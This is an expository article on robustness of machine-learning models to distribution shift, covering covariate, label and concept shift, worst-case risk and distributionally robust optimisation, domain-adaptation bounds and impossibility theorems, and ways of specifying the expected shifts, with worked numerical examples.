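# Robustness to the distribution shifts a deployed model will actually meet

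## Distribution shift and the claim to be examined

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A program that looks for tumours in tissue slides may be trained on slides from a few hospitals and then used at others with different patients and equipment. A spam filter is trained on one year's spam, and the next year spammers write something different. Accuracy can fall a long way in such cases, and the usual checks don't detect the drop because they assume that new data come from the same source as the training data.

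Researchers approaching the problem from different directions gave it different names. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found it called "concept drift", "changing environments" and "fracture points", among other names. They recommended "dataset shift" for any case in which training and test data follow different distributions. Recent papers mostly use "distribution shift" for the same thing.

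Nobody has built a model that copes with every such difference, and there are good reasons to think nobody can. A more modest standard is therefore that a model should stay safe and accurate under the shifts it will plausibly meet in deployment.

### What a test score measures

Let P be the training distribution, from which the model's training examples come. Let Q be the deployment distribution, which governs the inputs the model meets in use and the correct answers to them. Both range over pairs (x, y), where x is an input, such as an image, and y is the correct answer, such as "tumour". A model f turns x into a prediction f(x). A loss function ℓ puts a number on how bad that prediction is; the simplest gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The model's expected risk is its average loss over a whole distribution:

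R_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(x), y)] and R_Q(f) = E_Q[ℓ(f(x), y)]

E_P is the average over pairs drawn from P, and E_Q is the average over pairs drawn from Q. With the 0-or-1 loss, R_Q(f) is the chance that the model gets its next real case wrong, which is what a hospital wants to know.

Nobody can compute either quantity exactly, because nobody has the whole distribution. Training therefore minimises the average loss over a finite set of examples from P. Developers then evaluate the model on a held-out test set of other examples from P, which it did not see in training. As the test set grows, the average loss on it approaches R_P(f), but the difference between R_P(f) and R_Q(f) stays the same.

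*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a real startup that was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. Healthy older men were harder to recruit than patients, so the startup collected its healthy samples from students on a university campus. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and alcohol consumption. It would have scored just as well on a held-out test set from the same collection, but that score would have been a poor guide to its accuracy in a clinic, where the healthy men are old too.

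### Kinds of shift

Researchers usually classify distribution shifts by splitting the joint distribution of inputs and answers, P(x, y), into two factors and identifying which one has changed. One way to split it is P(x) times P(y | x), where P(x) is how often each input occurs and P(y | x) is how likely each answer is given that input. The other is P(y) times P(x | y), where P(y) is how often each answer occurs and P(x | y) is how the inputs are distributed when that answer is correct.

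In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same ("covariate" is statisticians' term for an input variable). For example, a model that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs might then have to do it with cartoons, where the animals are drawn differently but the correct labels are still "cat" and "dog".

In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. For example, a disease becomes more common but its symptoms don't change. What the model learned about the disease's symptoms is still correct, but a patient with borderline symptoms is now more likely to have the disease, so the best threshold between "ill" and "healthy" has moved.

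Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), meaning that the correct answer for the same input changes. For example, people in different parts of the United States use different names for soft drinks, so a translation system that learned one region's word gives the wrong word in a region that uses another.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues tie the choice of factors to cause and effect. Covariate shift suits problems where the input causes the answer, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and label shift suits those where the answer causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. They regard concept shift as the hardest of the three. It is also the easiest to miss, since the inputs can look the same as before. They thought cases where both factors change together were rarer, and wrote that "we currently consider them impossible to solve". But a language model faces that combination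 when its users bring new topics and the facts about some of those topics have changed since training.

A second way to sort shifts is by where the data come from. A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, camera, country or user. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of shifts from real applications, treats both training and test data as mixtures of domains. If domain d has distribution P_d and its shares in training and in use are p_d and q_d, then P is the sum of p_d P_d over all domains, and Q is the sum of q_d P_d.

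Deployment may bring domains that were absent from training, such as a hospital that supplied no slides. Researchers call this problem domain generalization. Deployment may also bring the old domains in new proportions, which they call subpopulation shift. For example, a filter for abusive comments may have seen few comments about some minority in training and now serve a forum where that minority is the main subject. When only the proportions change, the training data contain examples from every domain the model will meet, though perhaps not many. They contain none from a new domain, so performance there depends on how much the new source resembles the old ones. Some problems combine the two shifts, as when satellite images come from familiar regions but from later years.

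### The shift set and the worst-case risk

A developer seldom knows Q in advance. What one can sometimes write down is a collection of candidates. Call it S, the shift set: the deployment distributions under which the model has to perform. The technical literature calls it an uncertainty set. The model's worst-case risk is the highest expected loss it has under any of them:

R_S(f) = sup { R_Q(f) : Q in S }

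The supremum, "sup", is the smallest number that no R_Q(f) in the collection exceeds. If the collection contains a worst distribution for the model, the supremum is the risk under that distribution. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, use this quantity to examine a finished model before release. A low value is grounds for confidence, and a high value comes with a description of the distribution that produced it. One can also train a model to make R_S(f) as small as possible, which is called distributionally robust optimisation.

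The worst-case risk depends on which distributions S contains. If S contains only P, the worst-case risk is R_P(f), which an ordinary test set estimates. Most training follows this standard by default, which assumes that the distribution will not shift.

If the set includes every distribution, the standard becomes too strict to be useful. For any model, there is a distribution Q that always produces the same input, paired with an answer the model doesn't give. Under the 0-or-1 loss, every model therefore has a worst-case risk of 1, however good it is, so worst-case risk can't help anyone choose between models.

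The remaining choice is to include in S the shifts one expects in deployment. In an example from Thams and colleagues, a model predicts whether a patient has a disease from the patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the test result if there is one. The order itself is informative because doctors tend to test people who seem ill. But testing policy can change. If S allows any change in who gets tested, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones, and no such hospital exists. A model that used only age would be safe against this case but would throw away useful information. Thams and colleagues therefore limit how far testing rates can move and look for the worst case within those limits.

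Adding a distribution to S can raise the worst-case risk but never lower it. Gotoh and Kim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that optimising for the worst case trades off ordinary performance against robustness, and that the choice of set determines the kind of robustness gained.

Training for the worst case sometimes lowers average accuracy only slightly. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land, with most birds in the training set on the matching background. Of 4,795 training images, only 56 showed a waterbird on land. A standard network got 97.3% of test images right on average and 60.0% in its worst group. They then took S to be every possible mixture of the four combinations of bird and background.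 The risk of a mixture is an average of the groups' risks and can't exceed the largest of them, so the worst-case risk over S is the risk of the worst group. Minimising that risk, with a strong penalty on large weights to stop the network from memorising its examples, raised accuracy in the worst group to 84.6%, with the average at 96.6%. On a second task, telling hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the same training left the worst group at 41.1% without the penalty and raised it to 86.7% with it.

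The gain applies to new mixtures of those four groups. Blurred photographs and birds in city streets lie outside S, and the 84.6% is not evidence of how the model would perform on either.

A shift set does not need a sharp boundary. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) analyses a method that sets a tolerable expected loss, τ, and lets the loss exceed τ only in proportion to the distribution's distance from a reference distribution. This avoids having to decide where the plausible shifts stop, but someone still has to choose the measure of distance, and that choice determines which changes count as large.

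### The argument in four premises

The case for holding models to the expected shifts runs as follows.

1. No model can be robust to every shift.
2. People can describe the shifts they expect in a deployment well enough for the description to be useful.
3. Developers can test models on those shifts.
4. Tests on other shifts are poor substitutes.

If all this is right, we can reasonably demand that a model have low worst-case risk over the shifts it will plausibly meet in deployment.

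The impossibility has the strongest support. In an example from *Environment and Distribution Shift*, the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped from tomorrow, while the photographs stay the same. Nothing in the training data or the new photographs distinguishes that world from the present one, so a model that is right in one must be wrong in the other. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) makes the general point that no model can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels, and that the only remedy is to learn again from new information. Koh and colleagues assumed this when they chose the datasets for WILDS. They wanted problems that were hard but solvable, since models "cannot be expected to generalize to arbitrary distribution shifts".

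It is much less certain that people can describe the expected shifts. Sagawa and colleagues could write down their four groups because they already knew that the background was misleading. Thams and colleagues had to know that testing policy might change. They also show how easily a reasonable-looking description can go wrong. In a simple version of the laboratory example, guarding against the worst 20% of patients sounds moderate, but it includes the absurd case of the hospital that tests only healthy patients.

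Testing on the expected shifts requires inputs that represent them, and enough of those inputs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists both among the minimum conditions for a safety evaluation. The second can be hard to meet. A model that does harm in 1% of cases has less than a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 299 harm-free trials. For a harm that occurs once in a million cases, the same formula gives about three million trials. The premise is much easier to grant for common failures than for rare ones.

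Koh and colleagues cite image models that withstand artificial corruptions, a substitute for real shifts, but still fail on photographs from a different dataset. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) observe that current safety tests for language models often use prompts from "a deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs", and that the results may not track behaviour in use. Such tests can still show what a model does under pressure, and the study's authors consider them crucial for rare and severe failures.

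Even if the four premises are true, they don't quite establish the conclusion. They rule out requiring robustness to every shift, but not requiring it for a limited set of shifts that goes beyond what anyone expects. That set could include a determined attacker, or an event that nobody thinks likely but that would be terrible. "Plausible" is a looser word than "probable", and much of the disagreement over this standard is about how loose it should be.

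### Why the question matters for safety

These definitions cover more than accuracy. If the loss is 1 when a model's response is harmful and 0 otherwise, R_Q(f) is the rate of harmful responses in use. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, connect failures under shift with malfunctions in self-driving cars and errors in clinical systems, and note that language models still produce inappropriate content under shift despite extensive work to prevent it.

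Good behaviour in training or testing is evidence about deployment only to the extent that the two are alike. For a loss between 0 and 1, R_Q(f) and R_P(f) can differ by at most the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If that distance is 5 percentage points, a model that did harm in 0.1% of cases drawn from P might do harm in up to 5.1% of cases in deployment. The real figure could be far lower, but we can't tell from the test score alone where in that range it lies, and the range is much too wide for a serious harm.

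Deploying a model can itself change Q, even if P matched it perfectly at first. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a lender whose model has learned that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans and applicants in sneakers default. Once the lender starts basing decisions on footwear, all applicants soon wear Oxfords without becoming any more likely to repay, and the pattern the model learned no longer holds.

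## Why no model can be robust to every shift

Swapping the labels "cat" and "dog" is enough to refute a claim of robustness to every shift, but the example can seem contrived because nobody expects it to happen. A more realistic version of the argument requires only some inputs that the training data do not cover, and most real deployments include such inputs.

### Two labelling rules that fit the same data

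Suppose a task has two possible answers, 0 and 1. Let U be a set of inputs that never occur in training, such as X-rays from a make of scanner that none of the training hospitals owned. Let g and g′ be two labelling rules that agree on every input outside U and disagree on every input inside it. The correct answers follow g in one possible world and g′ in another.

1. The training examples are the same in both worlds, because they all lie outside U. A training algorithm therefore produces the same classifier, h, in both.
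2. For any input x in U, g(x) and g′(x) differ. Only two answers exist, so h(x) matches exactly one of them.
3. Suppose all the inputs in deployment come from U. The inputs that h gets wrong in one world are exactly the ones it gets right in the other, so its error rates in the two worlds sum to 1.
4. If two numbers sum to 1, at least one of them is one half or more.

A coin toss has an error rate of one half in both worlds, so no training method can guarantee a lower error rate on U than guessing.

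If only a share q of the deployment inputs falls in U, the two error rates sum to at least q, so one of them is at least q/2. For example, if a new scanner supplies a tenth of the X-rays, the error rate is at least 5% in one of the worlds. The lower bound on the error rate on U rises with the number of possible answers. With k answers, we can construct k rules so that, at each input in U, every answer is correct under exactly one rule. The classifier is then wrong under k − 1 of the rules at each input, so under some rule its error rate on U is at least 1 − 1/k, which is 90% for ten answers.

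A bigger model or more examples from P would not change this, and neither would unlabelled inputs from U, which look the same in both worlds. Some correct answers from U would help, as would a reason to think that g is right and g′ is wrong. Radiologists usually have such a reason, since a fracture looks much the same on any scanner. But that is knowledge about how Q relates to P, and relying on it means leaving the world of g′ out of the shift set. A model may still succeed on the new scanner, but the proof shows that a guarantee of success has to rest partly on an assumption about which shifts can happen.

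### A bound on deployment error

Researchers have worked out what such an assumption has to contain. Their problem is domain adaptation, which means learning to do well on Q from labelled examples of P, with few or no labelled examples of Q. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known result, here without the extra term that allows for finite samples:

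R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

The result applies to tasks with two possible answers and holds for every classifier h in H, the set of classifiers from which the training method chooses. R_P(h) is the error rate of h on the training distribution.

The divergence d(P, Q) measures how differently the two distributions spread their inputs, so far as members of H can pick up the difference. Take any two classifiers h and h′ in H and compare how often they disagree on inputs from P with how often they disagree on inputs from Q. The divergence is twice the largest gap:

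d(P, Q) = 2 sup { |Pr_P[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − Pr_Q[h(x) ≠ h′(x)]| : h, h′ in H }

The formula doesn't use correct answers, so unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the divergence. One marks every training input 0 and every deployment input 1, then looks for the classifier that best tells them apart, among those that flag the inputs on which two members of H disagree. The divergence is close to 0 if the best classifier does no better than chance, and 2 if it separates the two sets perfectly. The total variation distance, by contrast, can't be estimated accurately from finite samples for arbitrary distributions. However, the divergence depends on H. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two overlapping samples that a linear classifier can't separate and a nonlinear one separates fairly well, so the same two distributions are close for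 the linear class and distant for the nonlinear one.

The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single member of H achieves on both distributions:

λ = min { R_P(h) + R_Q(h) : h in H }

Call the classifier that achieves it h\*. The bound then follows in three steps.

- If h is wrong on a deployment input, either h\* is wrong too or the two disagree. So R_Q(h) ≤ R_Q(h\*) + Pr_Q[h ≠ h\*].
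- By the definition of the divergence, Pr_Q[h ≠ h\*] ≤ Pr_P[h ≠ h\*] + ½ d(P, Q).
- Where h and h\* disagree on a training input, one of them is wrong. So Pr_P[h ≠ h\*] ≤ R_P(h) + R_P(h\*).

Adding these up gives R_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + R_P(h\*) + R_Q(h\*), and the last two terms are λ.

Calculating λ requires R_Q, which requires correct answers from the deployment distribution. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example of how much can depend on those answers. In it, 100 training inputs alternate with 100 deployment inputs along a line, and the correct answer for every training input is 0. H is the set of threshold classifiers, which answer 1 to the left of some point and 0 from there on. Two thresholds disagree on an interval, which contains at most one more point of one kind than of the other, so d is only 0.02. The classifier that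 answers 0 everywhere makes no errors in training.

If the correct answer for every deployment input is also 0, then λ = 0 and the bound limits the deployment error to 1%. If the correct answer for every deployment input is 1, then λ = 0.99, because moving the threshold to the right to fix one deployment point misclassifies a training point next to it. The bound then rises to 100%, and the classifier is wrong on every deployment input. Both cases have the same training data, test score and unlabelled deployment inputs.

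Redko and colleagues call λ the "nonestimable term" and note that estimating it usually requires at least some labelled data from Q. Most of the later bounds in their survey contain a similar term.

### The impossibility theorems

The impossibility theorems show that no algorithm can guarantee good performance in general when d or λ is large. An upper bound alone can't show this, because it may be loose. The theorems apply to algorithms that receive a labelled sample from P and an unlabelled sample from Q, both as large as one likes. Ben-David and colleagues consider three assumptions that might make the task possible: that d is small, that λ is small, and that the shift is a covariate shift, so the correct answer for a given input never changes.

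The bound implies that a small d and a small λ are enough together. Covariate shift with only one of the two small is not enough. In either case, one can fix P and the deployment inputs in advance, with the small quantity as close to zero as one wants. Then, for any algorithm and any sample size, some labelling rule satisfies both assumptions but gives the resulting classifier an error rate of at least one half on Q, with probability at least one half.

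The alternating points prove the case where d is small. Covariate shift holds because no input occurs in both distributions, so no input can have two different labels. Let g label all the deployment points 1 and let g′ label them all 0. The algorithm receives the same samples under either rule, and its two error rates sum to 1. For each possible pair of samples, its error rate is therefore at least one half under g or g′. It follows that under at least one of these rules, the algorithm has an error rate of at least one half with probability at least one half over the samples, as the theorem requires. Under either rule, some threshold classifier makes no errors on Q, so the task would be easy with deployment labels.

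For the case with a small λ, suppose the training inputs cover the whole line. Their correct answer is 1, except on a stretch near the right-hand end that holds 2% of them, where it is 0. The last 1% of training inputs lie to the right of that stretch, and their correct answer is 1 again. The deployment inputs all fall in this last region, in between the training inputs. If the correct answer for the deployment inputs is 1, a classifier that always answers 1 is wrong only on the 2% stretch, so λ is at most 0.02. If it is 0, a threshold placed just before the stretch is wrong only on the last 1% of training inputs, so λ is at most 0.01. A good joint classifier exists in either case, but we can't tell from the data which one it is.

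Giving more weight to the training examples that most resemble the deployment inputs can help or hurt, depending on the correct answer for those inputs. On this line, if the correct answer in deployment is 1, reweighting brings the deployment error towards 0, whereas ordinary training gets nearly everything wrong. If the correct answer is 0, the results are reversed.

P and Q share no inputs in these constructions, so covariate shift arguably holds only on a technicality. Ben-David and colleagues reply that giving every missing point a tiny probability would not change the outcome much. With enough data an algorithm would eventually see every point's label, but the amount needed may be far out of reach. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that even under very strong assumptions about how P and Q are related, the required sample size grows without limit as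 the number of possible inputs grows. They also found settings where most of the sample can be unlabelled inputs from Q, which are often much cheaper to collect. Overlap between P and Q gives little reassurance for photographs or text, where exact repeats are rare.

Sometimes a model fails because it is too inflexible, even when the training data include every correct answer. Redko and colleagues describe a 2012 theorem about three points in a row, where the correct answer is 1 at both ends and 0 in the middle. The training data cover all three points, but the classifier must be a single straight boundary with 1 on one side and 0 on the other, and no such boundary gets all three right. In deployment, only the middle point and one of the ends occur, equally often. Some boundary would get both right, but every boundary is wrong at least half the time for one of the two possible ends. Unlabelled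 inputs from Q are enough to solve the problem here, because they show which end occurs.

Ben-David and colleagues say that an assumption should be precise enough to analyze mathematically and strong enough to imply a guarantee, and that an expert in the field should be able to judge whether it holds. They had the impression that very few of the assumptions then in use met all three requirements.

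### Shifts in directions that training did not cover

The alternating points are an extreme case, since the data are silent about every deployment input. More often the training data cover some kinds of change and not others. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, worked out how much robustness is possible then, for a linear model. The data come from several environments, such as laboratories, and in each one

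X = Z + η and Y = β·X + ξ

X is a list of inputs and Y is the number to predict. Z is the part of the inputs that shifts from one environment to the next. The coefficients β, which give the true effect of each input on Y, are the same in every environment, and so is the distribution of the noise terms η and ξ. The noise terms may be correlated, because an unmeasured factor may influence both X and Y.

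Such a hidden factor makes it hard to tell a true effect from a coincidence. If an input shifted between training environments, one can check whether Y shifted with it, but otherwise the data can't separate the input's effect from the hidden factor's. Kostin and colleagues prove that the training data determine β only along the directions in which the inputs shifted during training. When deployment shifts stay within those directions, the data also determine the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk, even if the rest of β remains unknown. When deployment brings a shift in a new direction, that predictor is only partially identified, meaning that the training data are compatible with a set of candidates for it.

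Suppose a model has one input, which did not shift in training, and the training data fit a true effect of +1 and a true effect of −1 equally well because a hidden factor could account for the difference. In deployment the input shifts by a, so the outcome Y moves by +a or −a. A predictor that gives the input a weight b moves its prediction by ba. In the worse case, the movements of Y and the prediction differ by (1 + |b|)·|a|, which adds (1 + |b|)²a² to the squared error. If a is large, the best choice is to ignore the input (b = 0), but the shift still adds a² to the squared error.

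In general, too, the lowest achievable worst-case risk levels off when deployment shifts stay in the directions seen in training, however strong the shifts become. When there are shifts in new directions, that risk grows in proportion to their mean square. No algorithm can improve on this limit, because it comes from what the training distributions leave undetermined.

Kostin and colleagues also tested the idea on measurements of gene activity in single cells. Each of their 28 problems was to predict one gene's activity from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. The training data combined undisturbed cells with cells in which experimenters had disabled one of the three predictor genes. The test data mixed cells with that same gene disabled and cells with a different predictor gene disabled. Two existing robust methods did best when the test data included no newly disabled genes.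 Once some test cells had one, both methods did worse than ordinary least squares, which makes no attempt at robustness. The predictor built to allow for unseen directions did better, and its advantage grew with the share of those cells. This is one dataset, but the cells were not designed to follow the linear model, so the pattern is probably not just a result of the model's assumptions.

### What very broad robustness would require

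In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) argue that an agent that copes with a very large family of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. They represent the environment as a network of variables, with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each value of a variable given its causes. A shift is an intervention, meaning an outside change to one or more variables. Their family contains every "local" intervention, which replaces a variable's value with some function of that value alone, and every random mixture of local interventions. A local intervention might fix a temperature at 37 degrees, add two degrees to it, or turn every yes into a no.

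An agent's regret is the gap between its expected utility and the best possible. For almost all decision problems in this setting, if an agent has zero regret under every shift in the family, one can use its choices to reconstruct the causal network, including arrows and probabilities, for all the variables that affect utility. If the regret is at most some small δ, one can reconstruct the network approximately, with errors in the probabilities that grow in proportion to δ, though weak causal links may go undetected. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

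An agent's choices can reveal the unknown probabilities of the network. Suppose we mix two interventions in proportions p and 1 − p, and vary p until the agent's best decision changes. At that point two decisions have equal expected utility, which gives an equation in the unknown probabilities. Enough mixtures give enough equations to solve for all of them.

Ordinary training data often don't determine the causal structure. Suppose hospital records show that fever and infection go together. The same joint distribution is consistent with infection causing fever and with fever causing infection. Now the hospital gives every patient a drug that lowers temperature. If infection causes fever, a normal temperature is no longer evidence of health, but if fever causes infection, the drug prevents infections. To choose well after this and similar changes, an agent has to know which causes the other,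 and that can't be determined from the records. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which intervention has taken place, which a deployed classifier often doesn't.

The family leaves out several shifts that real deployments bring. Richens and Everitt name selection bias, as when a clinic starts to see only patients whom another doctor has referred, and changes in the set of variables that make up the environment. Their main theorems also exclude changes of goal and tasks where the agent's decision alters the environment in a way that affects the outcome. The lender whose applicants all switch to Oxford shoes falls under that last exclusion, so low regret across the whole family does not imply low regret for the lender. Conversely, an agent that faces only a few interventions may manage without a full causal model, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

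### People, pretraining and certified robustness

People can often handle a new setting without being robust to every shift. Someone who learned to drive in Leeds can usually drive in Lyon. Ben-David and colleagues accept that adaptation works in practice for people, animals and machines, and attribute it to some similarity between the old setting and the new. In Lyon the streets are new and traffic drives on the other side of the road, but cars still take time to stop and a red light still means stop. If red meant go and nothing in view showed this, a good driver would do no better than a bad one.

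People also learn after they arrive, and each correction they get is a labelled example from Q. In their work on the bound, Ben-David and colleagues consider training with weight α on labelled deployment examples and 1 − α on the original data. Apart from sampling error, the error that this training minimises differs from the true deployment error by at most (1 − α)(½ d(P, Q) + λ). As α approaches 1, the gap between the distributions stops mattering, but the estimate is noisy if there are few new examples. This is a good reason to keep training a model during deployment, though it does not make a fixed model robust to every shift.

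Broad pretraining is a more serious objection. A language model trained on a large part of the internet has seen examples of medicine, law, poetry and bad spelling, so many inputs that would once have been out-of-distribution are now familiar. In terms of the two labelling rules, pretraining enlarges P and shrinks U. In the ideal case for the linear model, the training environments together shift the inputs in every direction, and the data determine β completely. But this works only because the linear model treats β as fixed, and facts do change. Two possible futures can share every document written before a language model's training ended and differ in who wins the next election. Without newer information, the model has the same chance of naming a given candidate in both futures, so it can't be reliably right in both. We need experiments to find out how much added variety in the training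 data helps with the shifts that do occur.

Finally, some classifiers come with proofs of robustness. A typical proof guarantees that no change to a given image below a certain size will alter the classifier's answer. Such proofs can be sound, but their shift set contains only small changes to inputs, and they protect accuracy only if those changes leave the correct answer the same. That assumption rules out a world where g′ holds. A new scanner may also alter the whole image by far more than the proof covers. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, makes the related point that a guarantee may depend on a threat model (a description of what an attacker can change) and that natural shifts need not fit it. Kostin and colleagues cite earlier findings that training against one kind of perturbation makes a model about as robust to another kind as ordinary training does. Methods that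 protect against every distribution within a fixed distance of P have a similar limit, since they guarantee nothing beyond that distance.

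## How to state which shifts are expected

The second premise is that people can describe the shifts they expect well enough for the description to be useful. In *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, Michel (2021) holds that a definition of shift that includes any difference between the training and test distributions is too broad to be useful, and treats which shifts are acceptable as an open question. Researchers have tried several ways of writing down the set of expected shifts, and each requires different knowledge in advance.

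Consider a detector that looks for pedestrians in camera images. It gets 2% of day images wrong and 20% of night images. One training image in ten was taken at night, so its average error on the training distribution is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

The developer expects some customers to use the model where up to 40% of the images are taken at night. At that share, the error is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 20% = 9.2%. The error rises with the share of night images, so 9.2% is the worst-case risk over the shifts the developer expects. A good description of those shifts should give a worst-case risk close to 9.2%.

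### A ball around the training distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation usually starts from a measure of how far a distribution Q is from P. The shift set is a "ball" containing every Q within some radius ρ of P. The developer only has to choose the measure and ρ.

A common measure is the chi-squared divergence. If Q makes a case w times as common as it is under P, then

χ²(Q, P) = E_P[(w − 1)²]

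In the expected shift, night images become four times as common (w = 4) and day images two-thirds as common (w = 2/3). The divergence is 0.1 × (4 − 1)² + 0.9 × (2/3 − 1)² = 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, so the ball needs a radius of at least 1.

That ball also contains every other distribution whose divergence from P is 1 or less. To find the worst of them, let ℓ be 1 when the detector is wrong and 0 when it is right, and let m be its average under P, which is 0.038. The weights w average 1 under P, so

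R_Q = E_P[wℓ] = m + E_P[(w − 1)(ℓ − m)]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last term is at most the square root of E_P[(w − 1)²] × E_P[(ℓ − m)²]. The first factor is at most ρ, and the second is the variance of ℓ, m(1 − m). The worst-case risk is therefore

m + √(ρ m(1 − m)) = 0.038 + √(1 × 0.038 × 0.962) ≈ 22.9%

The detector reaches this figure when the images it gets wrong become about six times as common and the rest become about 0.8 times as common.

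An error of 22.9% is worse than the detector would do if it worked only at night, yet only 18.5% of the images in this worst distribution are night images. The error is high because hard images make up a larger share of both groups, which the developer had no reason to expect. This raises the error rate to 65% at night and 13% by day. Someone who relied on the 22.9% figure might reject a good detector, or retrain it to do better on rare, difficult images at the expense of ordinary ones.

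A smaller radius doesn't solve the problem. With ρ = 0.08, the worst-case risk falls to 9.2%, but the ball allows at most 18.5% night images and excludes the shift the developer was worried about. Allowing only covariate shift doesn't help either. If each image has one correct answer, whether the detector is wrong depends only on the image, so the worst-case risk is again 22.9%.

Applying the same radius to the shares of day and night alone does help. If the night share is q, the divergence is (q − 0.1)²/0.09, which is at most 1 when q is at most 0.4. The worst-case risk is then 9.2%. The radius was reasonable, but the developer also had to specify what would change.

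A chi-squared ball can also be too small, because it only changes how common the existing cases are. If the training data had contained no night images, any distribution with night images would have infinite divergence from it, and no finite radius would include that distribution. The Wasserstein distance allows new inputs because it measures how far probability must move to turn P into Q. But it needs a sensible distance between two inputs, and Michel points out that nobody has a clear way to measure how close two sentences are in meaning.

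Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023) raise a more general objection to balls in *Causality-oriented robustness*. Real shifts often run in particular directions, but a ball extends equally far in every direction. A ball large enough to include a distant distribution in one direction therefore also includes many that will never occur.

Over-caution has a cost under the distribution that does turn up. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* gives a bound on this cost for Wasserstein balls. The excess loss is the model's loss under Q minus the lowest loss any model in the class could have there. With radius r,

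excess loss ≤ L × (distance from Q to the ball) + penalty(r) + terms that don't depend on r

L is the most the loss can change per unit of movement in the data. The first term shrinks as the ball grows and reaches zero once the ball contains Q. The penalty is the extra loss that the best model for P incurs on the worst distribution in the ball, and it grows with r. In the paper's simplest example, the first two terms add up to the larger of the shift size and the radius. In that example, too large a radius loosens the bound, and no radius makes it tighter than the bound for ordinary training.

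The paper also simulates a shop that orders two products before it knows the demand. Running out costs three or five times as much per unit as having stock left over, depending on the product. When the shop knew the size of the coming shift in demand but not its direction, robust ordering's advantage over ordinary ordering grew with the shift, though not in every direction. If the shop greatly overestimated the shift and demand rose mainly for the product with the cheaper shortages, robust ordering did worse. Even here the "ball" contained only normal distributions with different means, since an unrestricted Wasserstein ball would have produced the same order as ordinary training. The paper finds no principled way to set the radius from training data alone, so the developer has to get some information about the shift from elsewhere.

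### Mixtures of known groups

A developer who knows the relevant groups can let their proportions change and hold everything else fixed. Sagawa and colleagues used a method called group DRO, which allowed every mixture of their four groups of birds. For the detector, allowing every mixture of day and night includes a deployment entirely at night, so the worst-case risk is 20%. Capping the night share at 40% lowers the worst-case risk to 9.2%.

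This requires a list of groups and a record of which group each example belongs to. Such records are often missing, and some researchers have tried to manage without them. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) presents a method that adapts large pretrained models for tables without true group labels. Michel trains a second model, the adversary, to produce the distribution on which the first does worst. The shift set is then all the distributions the adversary can represent, so the adversary's design replaces the list of groups. Michel found that this gave more robust models than other versions of distributionally robust optimisation, but the shifts in such a set are harder to describe in plain words.

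Describing a shift as a mixture of groups fails when a group itself changes. Suppose the new customers work on unlit roads, where the detector gets 40% of night images wrong. If 40% of their images are taken at night, its error is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 40% = 17.2%, nearly twice the stated worst case, even though the share of night images is within the limit. The developer could split the night images into lit and unlit roads, but would need enough examples of each to measure the error. Splitting by ten yes-or-no attributes makes 1,024 groups, many of which will have very few examples.

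### Bounded changes to named factors

Thams and colleagues avoid some of this splitting by describing how the data arise. They write the joint distribution as a product of factors, such as the probability that a doctor orders a test given a patient's age and health. The developer names the factors that may change, and a parameter δ sets how far each one moves. For a yes-or-no variable, they add δ to the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no".

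In the detector's training data, the odds of night are 1 to 9. If night's share is 40%, the odds are 2 to 3, six times as high, so the expected shifts are those with δ between 0 and ln 6 (about 1.79). The developer could add a second factor, such as rain, with its own limit, and could let rain be more common at night.

One can estimate the risk at any δ from the original test data by reweighting them. Each night image counts four times and each day image two-thirds of a time, which gives 9.2%. With many factors, though, some weights become so large that the estimate depends on a handful of examples. The search for the worst δ is also hard in general. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the risk near P by a quadratic:

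R(δ) ≈ R(0) + gδ + ½hδ²

Let W be 1 for a night image and 0 for a day image. Then, over the training distribution, g is the covariance between the error and W, and h is the covariance between the error and (W − 0.1)². For the detector, g = 0.0162 and h = 0.0130, and at δ = 1.79 the formula gives 8.8%, close to the true 9.2%. The formula is less accurate for large shifts. At 90% night images it gives 23.4%, but the true error is 18.2%. It is useful because fast algorithms can find the worst case of a quadratic, even with many factors, as long as there is one limit on the overall size of δ.

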